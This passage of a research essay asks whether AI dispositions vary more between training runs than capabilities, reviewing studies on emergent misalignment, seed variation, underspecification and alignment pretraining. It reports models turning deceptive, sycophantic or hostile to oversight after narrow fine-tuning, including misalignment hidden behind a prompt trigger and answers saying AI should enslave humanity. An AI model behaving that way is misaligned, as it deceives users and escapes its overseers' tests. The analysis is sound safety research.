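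Several of Zhao and colleagues' results fit this. In the counting task, the failing group disappeared at the largest sizes. With 10% of MMLU questions in the mixture, copies of the smaller model had split, but copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is three times as large, all scored around the guessing rate or better. The larger model still split when it saw fewer MMLU questions, so the extra size only moved the edge to a different mixture. Every model has skills it has only just acquired, so a new, larger model would probably have unstable skills of its own, and these may well include the ones its developers are most interested in.

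An experiment by Zhao and colleagues doesn't fit the objection. They trained small models to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A model could instead learn to move whichever auxiliary verb comes first, which gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Both rules gave the right answer on every question in the training data. On test sentences where the rules disagree, the scores of models with three layers clustered around 70%. With six layers, most models scored 100% and some scored 0%. The larger models had mastered a rule, but which one depended on the seed. More capacity made the split sharper because the split came from a choice that the training questions left open, not from the difficulty of the skill.

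There are two other objections to Zhao and colleagues' evidence. Most of the models were tiny, and the copies of Qwen had two layers wiped, which no developer would do in normal training. The wiping probably exaggerates how often a run loses the answer format. But it doesn't explain the addition and grammar results, which came from models trained from scratch, or the BERT results, which came from an intact pretrained model.

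The objection also applies to dispositions. If training instils a habit of refusing certain requests in about half of runs, that habit will vary between seeds for the same reason a half-learned skill does. Comparing a well-learned skill with a half-instilled habit would make dispositions look more sensitive than skills even if the two were equally sensitive.

### What nobody has measured

We still don't know whether the well-learned skills of current models vary between runs. The 32-billion-weight models had steady pass rates, but those rates cover many programming problems and could hide changes in particular skills. The BERT study tested 30 narrow grammatical categories across 100 runs, and none of the studies of larger models comes close in either respect.

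Cost is the main reason for not repeating training runs. The 3-billion-weight experiments in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* used about 1.07 trillion tokens, so the researchers ran most of their settings once. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) looked for a cheaper way to estimate the variation between runs. They trained 20 models of about a billion weights, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks that varied more between these runs also tended to vary more between successive saved versions of one run, with an R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order. They therefore use the variation within a run to estimate the variation between runs.

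That works for ordinary jitter but would miss the splits described above. By late in a run, the model has already settled on one strategy, so a BERT that has learned the shortcut will fail the swapped sentences in every version saved after that and look stable.

A small number of reruns can also miss variation in a skill. If a skill fails to appear in one run out of 20, three runs will all have it about 86% of the time, and ten runs will all have it about 60% of the time.

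## How much dispositions vary between training runs

Some skills vary a good deal between training runs, so showing that dispositions are more sensitive to training details requires evidence that they vary even more. Most experiments on dispositions deliberately change the training data, and only a few repeat the same training with a new random seed.

### Training on insecure code

The best-known evidence that dispositions are sensitive to training details is the emergent misalignment experiment in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, and the model became broadly misaligned. They found the same effect in other models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, according to Nature Asia, a site run by *Nature*'s publisher.

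GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code before the fine-tuning, but did so more than 80% of the time afterwards. Nature Asia reports that its rate of misaligned answers on a chosen set of unrelated questions also rose, from 0% to about 20%, with some answers claiming that AI should enslave humanity. This shift is large in log-odds as well as in percentage points. Even if the original model's true rate had been 1%, a rise to 20% would be 3.2 in log-odds, more than twice the difference that Gupta and colleagues produced just by rescoring the same answers.

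The effect depended on details of the training data. *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that it disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. In another experiment, models trained to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the prompt were misaligned only when the trigger was present. A behaviour test without the trigger would have missed the misalignment, so tests can understate how much a disposition has changed.

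The starting model matters as well. Fine-tuning on insecure code had greatly increased GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' eight standard questions. When Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models with public weights on the same kind of data, the average rate on those questions was 0.00 to two decimal places.

### Eight models and thirteen datasets

That result comes from EMERGE, the benchmark of eight unwanted behaviours that Domingues and colleagues built. To test how far the effects of narrow fine-tuning spread, they fine-tuned each of the eight models once on each of 13 datasets, producing 104 new models. The datasets included insecure code, wrong advice about law, money and medicine, wrong mathematics, and answers that flatter the user. Where a dataset came in several versions, they chose the most blatantly bad one. They removed test questions on the same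 subject as the training data, so that the score would reflect only behaviour that had spread beyond that subject.

They measure the change in each behaviour as a share of the room it had left to rise. If r is the behaviour rate before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, the shift is

Δ = (r′ − r)/(1 − r).

A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 means every response shows the behaviour. Domingues and colleagues call this headroom normalisation. They average Δ over the behaviours and datasets to get one number per model. Their capability score is the average change, in percentage points, on three tests: school science, arithmetic word problems and following instructions.

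The table gives both scores, the average unscaled rise in the eight behaviour rates, and the change in the share of answers the judges found coherent.

| Model | Mean shift (share of headroom) | Mean rise in behaviour rates (points) | Average capability (points) | Coherent answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 45.1 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 24.6 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
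| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 17.3 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 15.9 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 15.3 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 14.9 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 3.6 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | under 0.1 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

These results support the asymmetry claim less strongly than they first appear to, because the behaviour and capability scores are different kinds of number. Average capability moved by no more than 1.7 points in six of the models, and five of those six misbehaved more often. But the behaviour score scales each rise by the room left for it. Gemma-4-31B gave deceptive answers 70% of the time before any fine-tuning, which left only 30 points to rise, so an average rise of 12 points became a shift of 0.425. Scaling accounts for more than half of that model's mean shift and for a fifth to a third of the shift in the models above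 it.

Scaling can't explain the whole gap, though. A model that scores 80% on a capability test can lose at most 80 points, so a 1.7-point drop would be only 0.02 of the possible drop. The unscaled behaviour rates also rose by 15 points or more in five models.

Averaging over different numbers of tests doesn't explain the gap either. If each score varies equally and independently, an average of eight behaviours should vary less than an average of three tests, but it varied much more.

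### Skills that did move

Some capability scores changed much more than the average. Fine-tuning on wrong legal advice lowered the models' scores by an average of 10.6 points in school science, 5.6 in arithmetic and 0.3 in instruction following. Fine-tuning on wrong mathematics lowered arithmetic scores by 22.6 points. Domingues and colleagues leave that drop out of the capability score because the test covers the same subject as the training data. They leave out behaviour questions on that subject for the same reason.

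This is a sensible rule for measuring side effects, but the asymmetry claim also covers direct effects. Training on the dataset of flattering answers raised sycophancy by an average of 38% of the possible increase, measured on questions about subjects the training data did not cover. If the models had started at 80% on arithmetic, the loss of 22.6 points would be 28% of the possible drop. These figures are rough, and the sycophancy figure rests on only 71 questions, but they suggest that a skill can change about as much as a disposition when the training data target it.

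The same judges scored the same answers for coherence and for misbehaviour, and both results are rates of answers past a cutoff. In Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-12B, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-32B, the share of coherent answers fell by about as much as the misbehaviour rates rose, or by more. If writing coherent answers counts as a capability, these models lost a lot of it, even though their average score on the three capability tests fell by six points in one model and barely changed in the others.

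Whether coherence is a skill is debatable. A model that has learned to give short, blunt answers might seem confused to a judge but still be able to write well when asked. The drop in coherence could therefore be a loss of capability or a change of habit. A researcher could check which by prompting the fine-tuned models carefully and using their best result.

Domingues and colleagues also asked whether lost capability could explain the misbehaviour. Four of the eight behaviours, including sycophancy and deception, are measured by comparing an answer with a reference, so a model that forgets facts might look dishonest. But shifts in these four behaviours correlated only weakly with changes in capability (−0.04 to −0.27). Models trained on the same prompts with good answers had an average shift of −0.023 and gained an average of 0.14 points in capability, while models trained on bad answers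 had an average shift of 0.233. The change in dispositions therefore came mostly from the content of the answers rather than from fine-tuning itself.

One of these control models, Ministral-3-14B trained on secure code, shifted by 0.275, while no other control shifted by more than 0.090. Ministral-3-14B had the largest shifts overall, and the secure-code dataset was the only control dataset that did not reuse the prompts of its harmful counterpart.

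Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that fine-tuning models on even the highest-voted answers to chemistry questions from an online forum caused broad misalignment, though less than fine-tuning on the most downvoted answers did.

The near-zero result for Qwen3.8-27B is hard to interpret. Domingues and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In this model, the added weights reached the attention mechanism in only 16 of 64 layers, which may have limited how much training could change it. Its dispositions may be as easy to change as any other model's if training reaches more of it.

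EMERGE trained each model only once per dataset, so it can't estimate how much results vary by chance between training runs. The published confidence interval for Ministral-3-14B runs from 0.560 to 0.569, but it accounts only for the choice of test questions. A second run with a new seed could score well outside that range.

### The same overall rate, different behaviours

Domingues and colleagues checked how much a single misalignment rate leaves out by comparing their eight-behaviour results with the usual rate from the eight standard questions. In 1,317 of the pairs of fine-tuned models they compared, both models had the same single rate. In 68% of those pairs, the models' shifts in at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20. The largest difference within a pair had a median of 0.28. When they retested one model on a new random selection of questions, the largest difference was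 typically 0.07.

A single rate can miss changes in behaviour. The models trained on wrong mathematics averaged 0.00 on the standard questions, but their deception score shifted by 0.31. Deception was the behaviour that most often distinguished two models with the same rate. These comparisons need caution because the single rate is an absolute figure after fine-tuning, while the eight scores are changes from the original model, and Domingues and colleagues did not ask the original models the standard questions.

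The eight behaviours still moved largely together. Domingues and colleagues calculated the effective number of independent directions in which the shifts varied:

effective dimension = (Σλ)²/Σλ²,

where the λ are the eigenvalues of the table of correlations between behaviours. The result would be 1 if all eight behaviours rose and fell in lockstep and 8 if they were unrelated. It was 1.63.

If every pair of behaviours had the same correlation r, the effective dimension would be 8/(1 + 7r²), so a value of 1.63 implies that r is about 0.75. By the averaging formula, the mean of eight such behaviours keeps 88% of the spread of a single one, so comparing averages with averages would do little to reduce these shifts. But this correlation is across models and datasets. Behaviours might not move together in the same way between two seeds, because changing the seed does not add a dataset of bad examples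 that pushes them all in one direction.

### Documents about AI

Developers can also change dispositions during pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, documents about well-behaved AI systems cut misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, though they made up only about 1% of the training text. Before post-training, a similar quantity of documents about misaligned AI raised the rate only to 51%, while removing most discussion of AI instead lowered it to 31%.

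Each test question described a situation and offered one aligned and one misaligned action. The researchers wrote the documents to match the test, with about 2,800 aligned documents for each question. The aligned documents also lowered the rate of misaligned choices from 40% to 6% on 1,503 questions for which the researchers had written no documents, so the models had learned more than answers to particular questions. The documents about misaligned AI left the rate on these questions at 40%.

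After post-training, the model that had read about misaligned AI was less misaligned than the model with no added documents. The researchers suggest that learning about bad behaviour early may make that behaviour easier to remove in later training. Post-training can therefore reverse the apparent effect of pretraining data on a disposition.

The added documents cost at most 4 points of average capability. Individual tests tell a different story.

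| Result after post-training | No added documents | Documents about aligned AI | Change in points | Size of shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned choices, with a prompt asking for good behaviour | 34% | 9% | −25 | 1.7 |
| Average of seven capability tests | 49% | 45% | −4 | 0.2 |
| School science | 85% | 74% | −11 | 0.7 |
| Everyday physical reasoning | 66% | 55% | −11 | 0.5 |

Misalignment changed by about six times as many points as the capability average and a little over twice as many as the two worst-affected tests. The physical reasoning test offers two answers per question, so guessing scores 50%, and the model lost more than two-thirds of its lead over guessing.

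Comparing averages is fairer, because picking the two worst of seven tests exaggerates the capability loss and the misalignment rate is an average over many kinds of question. The gap is still large when averages are compared. But the added documents were about how AI systems behave, and nobody tried adding the same amount of text about a particular skill.

We also don't know what caused the 11-point drops. The researchers had the resources for only one run per recipe, and they note that the data's order changed along with its content. Models that received the documents only near the end of pretraining scored 83% on school science, almost the same as models trained without them. Whether the documents or the different data order caused the drops, they count against the premise that capabilities are less sensitive than dispositions to training details.

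The timing of the documents made much less difference to misalignment. After post-training, the rate was 13.2% when researchers spread the documents throughout pretraining and 15.2% when they added them only in the last 1%.

### Changing the learning schedule

Developers also choose the learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the weights, and a schedule that raises or lowers it during training. Zhang and colleagues varied the schedule while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice. In some runs the learning rate fell smoothly, in some it fell and then jumped back up, and in others it rose and fell in repeated cycles.

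They looked for a run that had learned the bad advice just as well but behaved better elsewhere. They checked every pair of runs for cases where the one with the lower training loss also had the higher alignment score, and recorded the largest such gap. On large tests, they found no gap big enough to matter.

| Number of questions | Largest gap on general questions | Largest gap on questions about harm |
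|---|---|---|
| 24 | 9.9 | 14.4 |
| 50 | 7.0 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 4.1 |
| 200 | 4.1 | – |
| 320 | – | 1.5 |

Alignment was scored from 0 to 100. Across the runs, scores on the 320 questions about harm had a correlation of 0.84 with training loss. The better a model had learned the risky advice, the worse it behaved in general, regardless of its schedule.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the large gaps on short tests to the small number of questions. That is probably right, but the gaps were too large to come from random variation in the answers. The team collected 100 answers to each question about harm, so each run's score on the 24-question test averaged 2,400 answers. Random variation would move that score by about 1 point at most, far less than the 14.4 points observed. If every run faced the same 24 questions, the runs must have differed in how they handled those questions, and the differences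 cancelled out over a longer test.

As the artifact hypothesis predicts, a narrow test of a disposition varied between runs and a broad one barely did, as with skills. Zhang and colleagues' finding is therefore evidence that broad misalignment is stable, but it leaves open whether a single habit is. They used only one model and one dataset for this experiment, and they changed the schedule rather than the seed.

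### Changing only the seed

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, varied the seed and measured both dispositions and knowledge in the same models. They tested 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgment. To test for anchoring, they used one prompt to ask what share of a budget the model would allocate, and another to ask the same question after first asking whether the share should be more than 74%. A model shows the bias if mentioning 74% raises its answer. The score is the difference between the average answers to the two prompts, on a scale from −1 to 1.

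Researchers fine-tuned two public models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, with three random seeds each. They compared how much the models' biases varied between seeds with how much their scores varied in 17 subject areas of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. On average, the biases varied slightly more. Some biases hardly changed, while others were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another.

Few other experiments come this close to comparing dispositions and capabilities fairly. The same runs produced both sets of scores, and each score covers one narrow bias or one subject area. The gap between dispositions and capabilities was small, which is hard to reconcile with the strong contrast in the asymmetry claim.

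Even that small gap may come from the difference in scales. A bias score can range over two units and an accuracy score over only one, so expressing both as shares of their range would halve the spread of the bias scores and probably make them less variable than the accuracy scores. Each bias score is also the difference between two averages, so it contains noise from both, and Itzhak and colleagues did not subtract measurement noise. However, three seeds give a poor estimate of spread, and cognitive biases are only one kind of disposition. For example, a tendency to be swayed by an irrelevant number may not respond to training as a tendency to flatter does.

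Averaging bias scores over seeds reproduced only part of the pattern in the original models. The averaged scores correlated with the original model's scores at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. Some of the mismatch could be chance, but the training also differed. The original developers had fine-tuned all the weights, while Itzhak and colleagues used LoRA and a much smaller version of one dataset.

### Pretraining or fine-tuning?

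Itzhak and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on the dataset normally used for the other. Models that shared a fine-tuning dataset should resemble each other if that data determined the biases, and models that shared a pretrained model should if pretraining did.

The models' bias scores depended more on the pretrained model than on the fine-tuning data. The researchers treated each model's 32 bias scores as a point and measured how well the points grouped together, using the silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly separate groups and about 0 for no grouping. The score was 0.104 when they grouped models by pretrained model, 0.028 by fine-tuning data and 0.014 at random. They found the same ordering among versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned.

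A score of 0.104 is still weak grouping. Models that started from different pretrained models were, on average, only about 12% further apart than models that started from the same one. OLMo and T5 differ in both architecture and pretraining data, so the experiment can't show which of these produced the difference.

Fine-tuning did have an effect. Before fine-tuning, both models scored close to zero on a test of whether a believable conclusion makes them accept an argument as logically valid. After its original fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. Fine-tuning brought out the bias, and most of the models kept the direction associated with their pretrained model even when the dataset changed. Fine-tuning can therefore change a score a lot even if the choice of dataset matters little.

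Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment also depends partly on what the model was like before fine-tuning. They scored how harmless pretrained models' answers to each question were before and after narrow harmful fine-tuning. The two sets of scores correlated at about 0.3 on average, which explains roughly 9% of the differences between questions. The pretrained models' internal activity as they read each question predicted 20–50% of the differences, leaving at least half unexplained.

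### Models from different developers

If dispositions depended mainly on luck or fine details of training, models from different companies should have little in common. Domingues and colleagues tested all eight models, which came from Alibaba, Google, Meta and Mistral, before fine-tuning them.

| Behaviour before fine-tuning | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Lowest to highest of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
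| Deception | 56.4% | 57.2% | 40.1–70.3% |
| Sycophancy | 25.7% | 19.5% | 5.8–47.8% |
| Hallucination (making up facts) | 34.8% | 27.7% | 18.1–45.7% |
| Discrimination | 7.0% | 7.1% | 2.0–17.4% |
| Help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | 6.8% | 7.1% | 2.2–8.6% |
| Dangerous content | 6.5% | 5.3% | 0.2–10.1% |
| Hostility to humans or human oversight | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0–0.6% |

The two Qwen3 models come from the same developer and differ about fourfold in size. Their rates are within 1.2 points of each other on every behaviour except sycophancy and hallucination. Those two rates depend partly on knowledge, since a model that doesn't know the answer is more likely to invent one or to go along with a user who is wrong. The similarity suggests that a developer can reproduce much of a model's behaviour in a separate model, although these were not repeat runs of one recipe.

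The similarities between companies are harder to interpret. All eight models almost never expressed hostility to humans, but every developer trains against that, and rates near zero can look similar even when the underlying tendencies differ a lot. For example, the highest and lowest rates of dangerous content are only 10 percentage points apart, compared with 30 for deception, but the gap in log-odds is larger for dangerous content (4.0) than for deception (1.3).

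## Whether the real divide is between what training tests and what it leaves open

In Itzhak and colleagues' experiment, dispositions varied only slightly more than knowledge, but other experiments found large shifts in dispositions alongside small changes in average skill. The best theoretical argument that dispositions are more sensitive to training details than capabilities are is based on how training works, not on how the results are measured. It may also explain why the evidence is so mixed.

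### The selection argument

Training favours whatever raises the score. A model that reasons more accurately does better at algebra, programming and predicting the next word of a news story, so nearly every training task pushes towards general skill, even if the developer sets up some tasks badly. Separate training runs should therefore produce about equally skilled models.

Dispositions are less constrained because different ones can produce the same rewarded behaviour. A model might answer customers politely because it tends to treat people well, or because it tends to please whoever is judging it. If both tendencies lead to the same behaviour on every training example, they earn the same reward, and incidental details of the training run could determine which one the model acquires. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has a version of this idea called the behavioural selection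 model, in which patterns of computation inside an AI model gain influence when the behaviour they cause earns reward, and quite different motivations can earn it equally well.

*The Policy Cliff* (2025) makes a related point mathematically. Write the reward that the developer really wants as

R_true = R_train + R_missing,

where R_train is the reward used in training and R_missing is everything it omits, such as a preference for a certain format. If two ways of answering earn the same R_train, both are optimal, and a small extra reward for one of them breaks the tie. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point with or without an explanation. A learner that maximises reward perfectly might explain always, never or half the time. If explanations earn another 0.01 points, the same learner will explain every time. Real training doesn't maximise perfectly, so the shift would usually be smaller. OpenAI's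 goblins fit this pattern, since an answer that mentions a goblin can be as correct as one that doesn't, and a reward for playful style tipped the balance.

The standard demonstration comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Researchers trained an agent to play a video game and rewarded it for collecting a coin, usually placed at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. It could still get through the level, but it was pursuing the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) points out that several goals can fit the same behaviour in training.

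This evidence has two weaknesses. First, it is often hard to distinguish a wrong goal from a failed skill, according to *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023). An agent that had never learned to recognise coins might behave in much the same way. Second, the experiment shows that a disposition can be wrong, not that it varies between training runs. If every run produced an agent that headed for the end of the level, the goal would be wrong but would not depend on the seed.

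Supporters of the argument add that experience corrects mistakes of skill but not of disposition. If a model has learned a wrong rule for leap years, its calendar program will produce wrong dates, and a capable model can trace the error and fix it. If it has learned to flatter people, no such error will reveal the mistake. This is a good reason to expect dispositions to generalise less well than skills, but not to expect them to vary more between training runs, since every run could produce a flattering model.

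### What the argument depends on

The selection argument depends on whether the reward changes when a property of the model changes. Suppose we can place some property on a scale φ, and the training loss depends on it as

L = L₀ + (k/2)(φ − φ₀)²,

where φ₀ is the value with the lowest loss and k is how steeply the loss rises on either side. If every run ends with a loss within δ of the lowest, φ can be anywhere within √(2δ/k) of φ₀. Making k a hundred times smaller makes that range ten times as wide, and if k is zero, the loss doesn't limit φ at all.

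Training tests the property when k is large and leaves it open when k is near zero. The formula is the same whether φ stands for skill at arithmetic or a tendency to flatter. Developers test some dispositions heavily, for example by rewarding refusals of harmful requests over many training examples. They also leave some skills open. McCoy and colleagues' BERT models could answer most training questions correctly using word overlap, so training put little pressure on them to learn sentence structure.

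Learning from mistakes also depends on feedback. A model gets no correction for bad arithmetic if it answers in one go and never sees the result, but it does get corrected for flattery if its developer penalises it. On what we can call the coverage view, a property's sensitivity to incidental training details depends on how well training covers that property, not on whether it is a capability or a disposition.

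### Underspecification

The coverage view builds on the problem of underspecification, which D'Amour, Heller and colleagues examined in fields from image recognition to medicine in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (preprint 2020, journal version 2022). A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data like the training data. Developers who choose models by their held-out scores can't tell these models apart, even if the models behave very differently elsewhere.

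They illustrate this with a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β measures how fast infected people pass on the disease and D is the number of days they stay infectious. Only this difference can be estimated from early case counts. The growth rate is 0.2 per day if β is 0.3 and D is 10, and also if β is 0.7 and D is 2, so both pairs fit the early data equally well. But in the model, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair and under 5% with the second.

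D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a fault in the data. If the training data reward a bad shortcut, every run should learn it, whereas underspecification produces runs with different faults. To look for these differences, they trained the same kind of model repeatedly, checked that the resulting models scored about equally on ordinary test data, and then gave them stress tests that each targeted one weakness.

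For language, they pretrained BERT-large, which has 340 million weights, five times with different seeds. They then fine-tuned each copy 20 times on each task, giving 100 models per task. One task was to rate how similar two sentences are. To measure reliance on gender cues, the researchers had each model rate how similar "a doctor is walking" is to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking", then subtracted the second rating from the first. They did the same for other professions and correlated the differences with the share of women in each profession in the United States. A correlation near 0 means the model's judgments don't follow the job statistics. The other task was to work out whom a pronoun refers to, with a similar test for gender cues.

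| Task | Ordinary test, range over 100 models | Correlation of gender cues with job statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity | 0.87–0.90 (correlation with human ratings) | 0.3–0.7 |
| Pronouns | 96.0–96.5% correct | 0.26–0.51 |

Reliance on gender cues varied with the seed. On the pronoun task, it varied about as much as earlier researchers had found across different types of model (0.31 to 0.55). Both pretraining and fine-tuning seeds mattered, and models from the same pretraining run tended to resemble each other. A model's rank on the ordinary test had little connection with its gender correlation (0.21 for sentence similarity and 0.08 for pronouns), so choosing the most accurate model would not reliably have given the least stereotyped one.

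The table's columns use different measures, so dividing one range by the other wouldn't show how much more sensitive the disposition was. The gender correlation also measures how closely a model's differences follow the job statistics, not how large they are, so a model with tiny differences could have a high correlation.

The study found the same pattern in skills. On the standard test of whether one sentence implies another, accuracy stayed between 83.4% and 84.4% across 100 models. Accuracy varied substantially more on most stress tests, which covered problems such as negation, spelling mistakes and misleading word overlap. D'Amour and colleagues replicated McCoy and colleagues' result with a larger BERT and showed that the pretraining seed matters too.

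Scores on different stress tests were mostly weakly correlated, so a run that did well on tests of misleading word overlap was hardly more likely to do well on tests of negation. Averaging many tests would therefore hide much of the variation in individual test scores, as the artifact hypothesis predicts.

Image recognition gives a cleaner example because every test uses the same scale. Fifty classifiers that differed only in their random seed averaged 75.9% on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, which training had not tested, they averaged 19.7%, with a much larger standard deviation of 2.4 points.

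### Four cases

If training coverage and the kind of property are separate questions, there are four cases to compare.

| | Training tests it | Training leaves it open |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Solving programming problems like those practised in training | Using sentence structure when a shortcut gives the right answer in training |
| Disposition | Refusing a plainly harmful request | What an agent does when it finds signs of fraud during an unrelated job |

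Each view implies how much these properties should vary between runs that differ only in their seed. The predictions below assume that researchers have matched the breadth of the tests, removed measurement noise and used the same scale.

| Property | Asymmetry claim | Artifact hypothesis, strong form | Coverage view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised programming | Low | About equal | Low |
| Sentence structure | Low | About equal | High |
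| Refusing a plainly harmful request | High | About equal | Low |
| Response to signs of fraud | High | About equal | High |

The strong artifact hypothesis concerns the usual comparison between skills and behaviours, so its supporters could accept that some skills vary more than others. But if they said the usual gap exists because developers train the skills they test and neglect many behaviours, they would be attributing it to training coverage rather than measurement. The weak form is compatible with any of these patterns, as long as current methods exaggerate the gap.

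The asymmetry claim and the coverage view predict the same results for practised programming and the response to fraud, so we can't use those cases to decide between them. The useful cases are a skill that training leaves open and a disposition that it tests.

Results on sentence structure count against the asymmetry claim. McCoy and colleagues' runs scored from 0% to 66% on the swapped sentences, while scores for practised programming varied by half a point or less in the 32-billion-weight models. This comparison is also uneven, because the models differ enormously in size and the programming score averages many problems.

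Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* that 150 small models all tended to refuse the plainest harmful requests, but the pretraining run strongly affected which unusual prompts got past their refusals. This fits the coverage view, although a rate near 0% or 100% can look steady because the scale compresses differences there. The evidence on novel situations is the thinnest. Nobody seems to have trained a current model many times and compared how the copies react to something like fraud, so the gender-cue results are the nearest substitute.

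The coverage view could become as hard to refute as the claim that a missing skill only needs a better prompt. If researchers classify a property as left open by training only after seeing it vary, no result could count against the view. They need to classify each property beforehand, by checking whether different behavior would have changed the model's score on any training example or its reward.

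### A test that stops partway through training

Developers can also test a property, such as refusal of harmful requests, at one stage of training and neglect it at the next. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned several models on new data, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model's harmfulness score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Some of that difference comes from randomly sampling the answers, but the result suggests that refusals may be less stable once training no longer rewards them.

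Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, showed how a hidden difference can emerge at a later stage. They took a partly pretrained model with a billion weights and continued its pretraining in six versions, each on a different type of text for the last 500 million tokens, about 1% of what the model had already read. All six then went through the same fine-tuning, which included examples of refusals, and scored within about one point of each other on refusal, instruction following and capability.

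Lu and colleagues next trained every version on the same pairs of better and worse answers. The refusal rate fell 32.2 points in the version whose pretraining ended with ordinary web text and 24.0 points in the version whose pretraining ended with text about safety. The standard deviation of each drop over three seeds was less than a point, so the final pretraining text mattered much more than the seeds of the later stages. When they instead used reinforcement learning to teach both versions to find greatest common divisors, the two learned the skill equally well, but the refusal rate again fell far less in the safety version.

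Here the skill stayed the same and the disposition differed, as the asymmetry claim predicts. But training rewarded the skill and no longer rewarded refusal, so the coverage view predicts the same result. The experiment could have separated these explanations by rewarding refusal throughout and testing an unrelated skill that later training neglected.

The effect nearly disappeared when the final text was much smaller relative to the earlier pretraining. A large model pretrained on trillions of tokens may therefore be less sensitive to the last text it is trained on.

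### Left open does not mean random

When training doesn't decide a behavior, something else may decide it consistently, such as the design of the network or patterns in the pretraining text. People who make the selection argument often infer instead that chance decides it.

In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) trained models towards one trait at a time, such as cooperation or risk-taking, and measured the changes in 23 others. These side effects were quite similar across three models, and those in one model predicted those in the others with a rank correlation of 0.71. One surprising side effect was that training for cooperation made all three models more willing to comply with harmful requests. Claude Opus 5.5's forecasts of the side effects were much less accurate, with a correlation of about 0.35. Side effects can therefore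 be fairly repeatable across models even when they are hard to foresee.

Two of the three models were the same 9-billion-weight model before and after post-training, which may have inflated the agreement. Hunter and colleagues also ran each combination only once, so they can't estimate how much the side effects vary between seeds.

Across all the training and prompting methods tested, the average side effect was about a quarter as large as the change in the targeted trait. Properties tested in training should vary little when only the random seed changes, but they can change the most when a developer changes the test itself, as arithmetic did after training on wrong mathematics.

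Longer pretraining may also settle some of what fine-tuning leaves open. *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, a forum post written in about two hours, notes that fine-tuned copies of BERT split into separate regions of the loss surface, but those of RoBERTa, a similar model with much longer pretraining, did not. It suggests that long pretraining makes one set of features stand out, so every fine-tuning run uses it. The post's guess, based on small models, is that today's large models will nevertheless behave more like BERT, because developers usually train them on each document only once.

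### A reply for the asymmetry claim

A supporter of the asymmetry claim can accept the coverage view and still argue that dispositions vary more in practice. Developers can write answer keys for mathematics and run programs to see whether they work, and they directly train most of the skills that customers pay for. But many of the most important dispositions concern situations that are rare, dangerous or hard to stage, such as an agent finding a way to avoid supervision.

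Suppose properties that training tests vary by 1 point between runs, and properties it leaves open vary by 6. If training tests 80% of the skills people care about but only 30% of the dispositions, the average spread is 2 points for skills and 4.5 for dispositions. Dispositions would be more than twice as sensitive, even though a skill and a disposition would vary equally if training tested both or neither. Correcting for noise, scale and averaging would not remove this gap.

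Training also tests many dispositions less precisely than skills. Developers often score answers with a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, and reward models are themselves underspecified. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and size. The largest models averaged 69.2% accuracy at judging helpfulness, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Yet when two reward models from different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time. Random picks would differ about 94% of the time, so the models agreed more often than chance, but language models trained against different reward models could still learn noticeably different habits.

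The reply is plausible, but the percentages in the example are invented, and nobody has counted how many important skills and dispositions training tests. Training may often leave dangerous skills untested, because developers have good reasons not to train a model to build weapons.

This reply also means dropping the idea that dispositions are unstable by nature. If poor coverage is the cause, developers should be able to make a disposition steadier by adding a suitable test to training, perhaps with little loss of performance. D'Amour and colleagues found that models predicting kidney injury from hospital records relied to varying degrees on the time of day. In a preliminary experiment, removing the time information did not change accuracy on the ordinary test. It is harder to write a training test for a situation that nobody has thought of.

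## How to compare the two on equal terms

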